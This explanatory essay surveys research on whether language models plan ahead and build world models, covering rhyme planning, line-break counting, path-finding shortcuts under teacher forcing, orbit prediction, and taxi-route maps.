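A poet who writes one word at a time without thinking ahead may reach the end of a line with no rhyme available. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model's features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end.

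When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending only when they did it at the line-break token. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. One line ended with "a timid hare" instead, which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal as well as the word.

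Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they reported that their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their study therefore shows that this kind of planning happens, but it doesn't establish how often.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and also causes it to produce earlier words that prepare for that word, which they call backward planning. They argue that finding the future word in the activations is not enough, because a probe could also forecast many later outputs of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though the program plans nothing.

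Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models of different sizes on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right more than 80 per cent of the time, while the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the models' internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had got it wrong made "an" much more likely.

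Couplets gave a weaker result. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent for the largest. But the words a steered model wrote before the new rhyme did not make it more likely. The model reached that rhyme just as often from a line it had written for the old one.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also report planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In one couplet, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether models prepare for a rhyme earlier in the line, the researchers removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Every model produced a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, although the remaining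 text did not require that rhyme.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. A slight tendency to prepare for a rhyme could produce above-chance results in Maar and colleagues' test but go undetected in Hanna and Ameisen's, where steering pushes the model towards the rhyme whichever line it reads. Both studies find stronger planning in larger models. Maar and colleagues also found planning in models that had only been pre-trained, though post-training strengthened it. Next-token training can therefore produce some planning without any reward for a finished couplet.

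### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study of line breaks that Alexander cites, shows a model looking one word ahead. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have a fixed maximum line width. A language model receives only a list of token numbers, so it can't see when a line is nearly full, as a person can.

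Suppose the limit is 50 characters and a line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, including the space before it, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it would bring the line to only 46.

To predict where a line of wrapped text will break, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens in the current line, works out the limit from earlier lines, and compares the two to estimate how much room is left. It then compares that room with the length of the word it is about to write. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations representing a count of 42 characters with those for other counts, the model's choice between "aluminum" and a line break changed accordingly. Erasing the part of the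 activations that represents the count did little harm to its predictions except where the next token was a line break.

The comparison uses several attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. One head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads respond differently to them, so the combined output clearly distinguishes the two. The training text never states the length of a line, and the model learned this method because counting helped it predict.

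The method is still an approximation. Suppose "aluminum" has a probability of 0.6 and "tin" has 0.4, and only "tin" fits on the line. An ideal predictor would give the line break a probability of 0.6. More generally, it would give the line break the total probability of all the words that are too long. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead appears to rely on the length of the most likely word.

### A route that training makes hard to find

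Next-token training can also prevent a model from learning to look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a task like finding a route on a simple railway map. Several lines run outwards from a central station and never meet again. The model reads a shuffled list of pairs of neighbouring stops and a destination at the end of one line, and has to print the route from the centre. The only difficulty is deciding which line to take. An easy solution is to work backwards from the destination, since each stop has only one neighbour nearer the centre.

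A common criticism of language models is that errors accumulate when they generate text from their own earlier output. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens has about an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but point out that such a model has still learned to predict well at each step. A program that checked the model's output and backtracked might correct its errors.

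The failure arises during training. In a method called teacher forcing, developers give the model the correct text so far at each step, even where it would have written something else. Once the model has the first stop on the route, it can find each later stop by searching the list for the previous stop's neighbour. It learns this shortcut quickly, and from then on, predicting the later stops does not help it learn to work backwards from the destination.

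Only the first stop is left to train the network to work backwards, and a partly correct method gets no reward there. Suppose working backwards takes five operations and the network has ten candidates for each. There are then 100,000 combinations, and one with four correct operations will usually still give the wrong stop. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the trick the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

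Researchers trained transformers and Mamba models, which have a different architecture, on up to 200,000 maps until the models made no mistakes on them. On new maps of the same shape, the models did no better than picking a line at random, so with five lines they were right about 20 per cent of the time. When the researchers started the models on a random line, nearly all of them followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the destination.

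Asking for the route in reverse order removed most of the difficulty, even for models trained from scratch. These models still predicted one token at a time, so next-token prediction can succeed on this task. It fails when the first token depends on reasoning that the model has no chance to write down. Another method replaced the correct stops with uninformative tokens during training, so that the model had to work out the whole route from the map. This also succeeded on some of the easier maps, but on most maps it made the task too hard for the models to learn even the training examples.

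Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may also explain why planning develops late in language models. Under teacher forcing, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still receives the correct "an". In reinforcement learning, it often has to continue from its own "a", so it may face more pressure to plan. Their experiments do not test this hypothesis.

### Orbits without Newton's law

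Deutsch argued that a formula for the positions of the planets does not explain why they move. Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well. Newton then explained the ellipses with a law that also covers other problems. According to this law, the force between the sun and a planet is

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore reduces the force to a quarter.

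Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would make the same advance. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, presented as lists of coordinates. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs.

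The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so it did not depend on distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, velocities and relative positions to another program, which recovered Newton's law every time.

This comparison favours the other program in one respect. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, because gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet is harder to move by the same factor. Representing that mass would therefore do little to improve the predictions of a model trained only on orbits, although the model needs the mass to calculate the force. This might explain some of the errors, but not a formula that leaves out distance, which the model could calculate from the coordinates.

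Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had learned rules that work only for particular tasks. They acknowledge that a different kind of network has recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, calls the reason for the transformer's failure unclear and sets out to find it. The experiment is strong evidence that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee that a model has learned the underlying law. It does not show that a transformer could never learn the law, or that a larger model also trained on physics books would fail the same way.

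Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares. Networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained one network further to reproduce the board. It often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced usually allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to continue the list of moves, and its original training had rewarded only that.

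### A taxi with an accurate map

In 2024 Vafa and other colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, the models predicted the next turn. The best model, trained on random routes, predicted a legal turn 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' outputs, it contained many impossible streets. They concluded that the models were far from having recovered the real map.

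Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the best model. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, a probe could detect with at least 90 per cent accuracy whether the taxi was there. To test for streets, they altered the activations to place the taxi at an intersection, then gave the model a turn to make. The response for the correct next intersection was the strongest for 77 per cent of streets and among the five strongest for 93 per cent.

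The model also uses the map. When the researchers changed its internal representation of the taxi's position to a point next to the destination, the model's next turn reached the destination in at least one trial for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test. A separate part of the activations represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

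Beckmann and colleagues traced the impossible streets to errors in how the model tracked the taxi's position. The model represents the map's 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. A typical trip began nine moves from its destination in training, but 32 moves away in the test that produced the tangled map. On long trips, the signal for the taxi's position could weaken until a different intersection became more active, and the model then made a turn that was legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Only 8.5 per cent of trips included any illegal turn. Strengthening the signal for the correct position removed much of the probability of an illegal turn.

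A visitor to Manhattan with a perfect street map can make the same mistake by misjudging which corner she is standing on, so her wrong turns do not show that her map is wrong. The 2024 study inferred a bad map from bad routes, which was reasonable given only the outputs but turned out to be mistaken for this model. Nobody has shown that the orbit model has a hidden version of Newton's law, though, and Vafa and colleagues gave it a fairer test by training it directly on forces.

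The taxi model also gives similar representations to intersections that allow the same turns, much as the Othello networks confuse boards that allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues treat this grouping as evidence that a network has learned something less than the real state of the game. In the taxi model, the grouping helps limit the effect of errors. If the model mistakes one intersection for another with the same legal turns, its next turn will still be legal, and it can often recover its true position from earlier stops.

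### What would count as a world model

Even an untrained network meets Dubois's formal definition of a world model, so that definition can't settle this dispute. Beckmann and colleagues take two stricter conditions from philosophy. First, the system's internal structure must match the structure of what it represents, as the taxi model's intersections and streets match Manhattan's. Second, the system must use that structure to produce its outputs. The taxi model meets both conditions, and so do the language models that tracked hidden processes, at least for the processes in the study.

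Vafa and colleagues also require transfer to new tasks, because scientists value a world model for helping them solve new problems. A network that has learned how planets move should be able to learn about forces from a few examples. The taxi model's map might fail this test if the model had to estimate walking times. Matching and use are enough to show that a system does more than repeat sequences, but transfer bears more directly on the goal-based definition of intelligence.

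Shortcuts and models can also exist in the same system. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku first activates features for Texas and then features for Austin, but its Dallas features also activate the Austin features more directly. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California's, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas could not have produced.

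A model can use a memorised table in a wide range of contexts. The feature that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers substituted the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The original feature can fairly be called a shortcut because it stores an answer, but the model has to recognise that the reference requires a sum before it can use that answer.

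Gilestro argues that findings of this kind make it harder to dismiss language models as crude mimics. The findings are also evidence against the view that any system trained to predict must work by superficial association. The orbit and railway experiments are equally strong evidence that learning to predict accurately does not always produce a model of the cause.

Beckmann and colleagues suggest asking which parts of modelling a system can do, and how reliably, instead of whether it has a world model. In the training run they followed, the taxi model learned which turns were legal and which direction to go before it learned to track its position precisely. Partway through training, it could therefore have passed a test of its street map but failed a test of position tracking.
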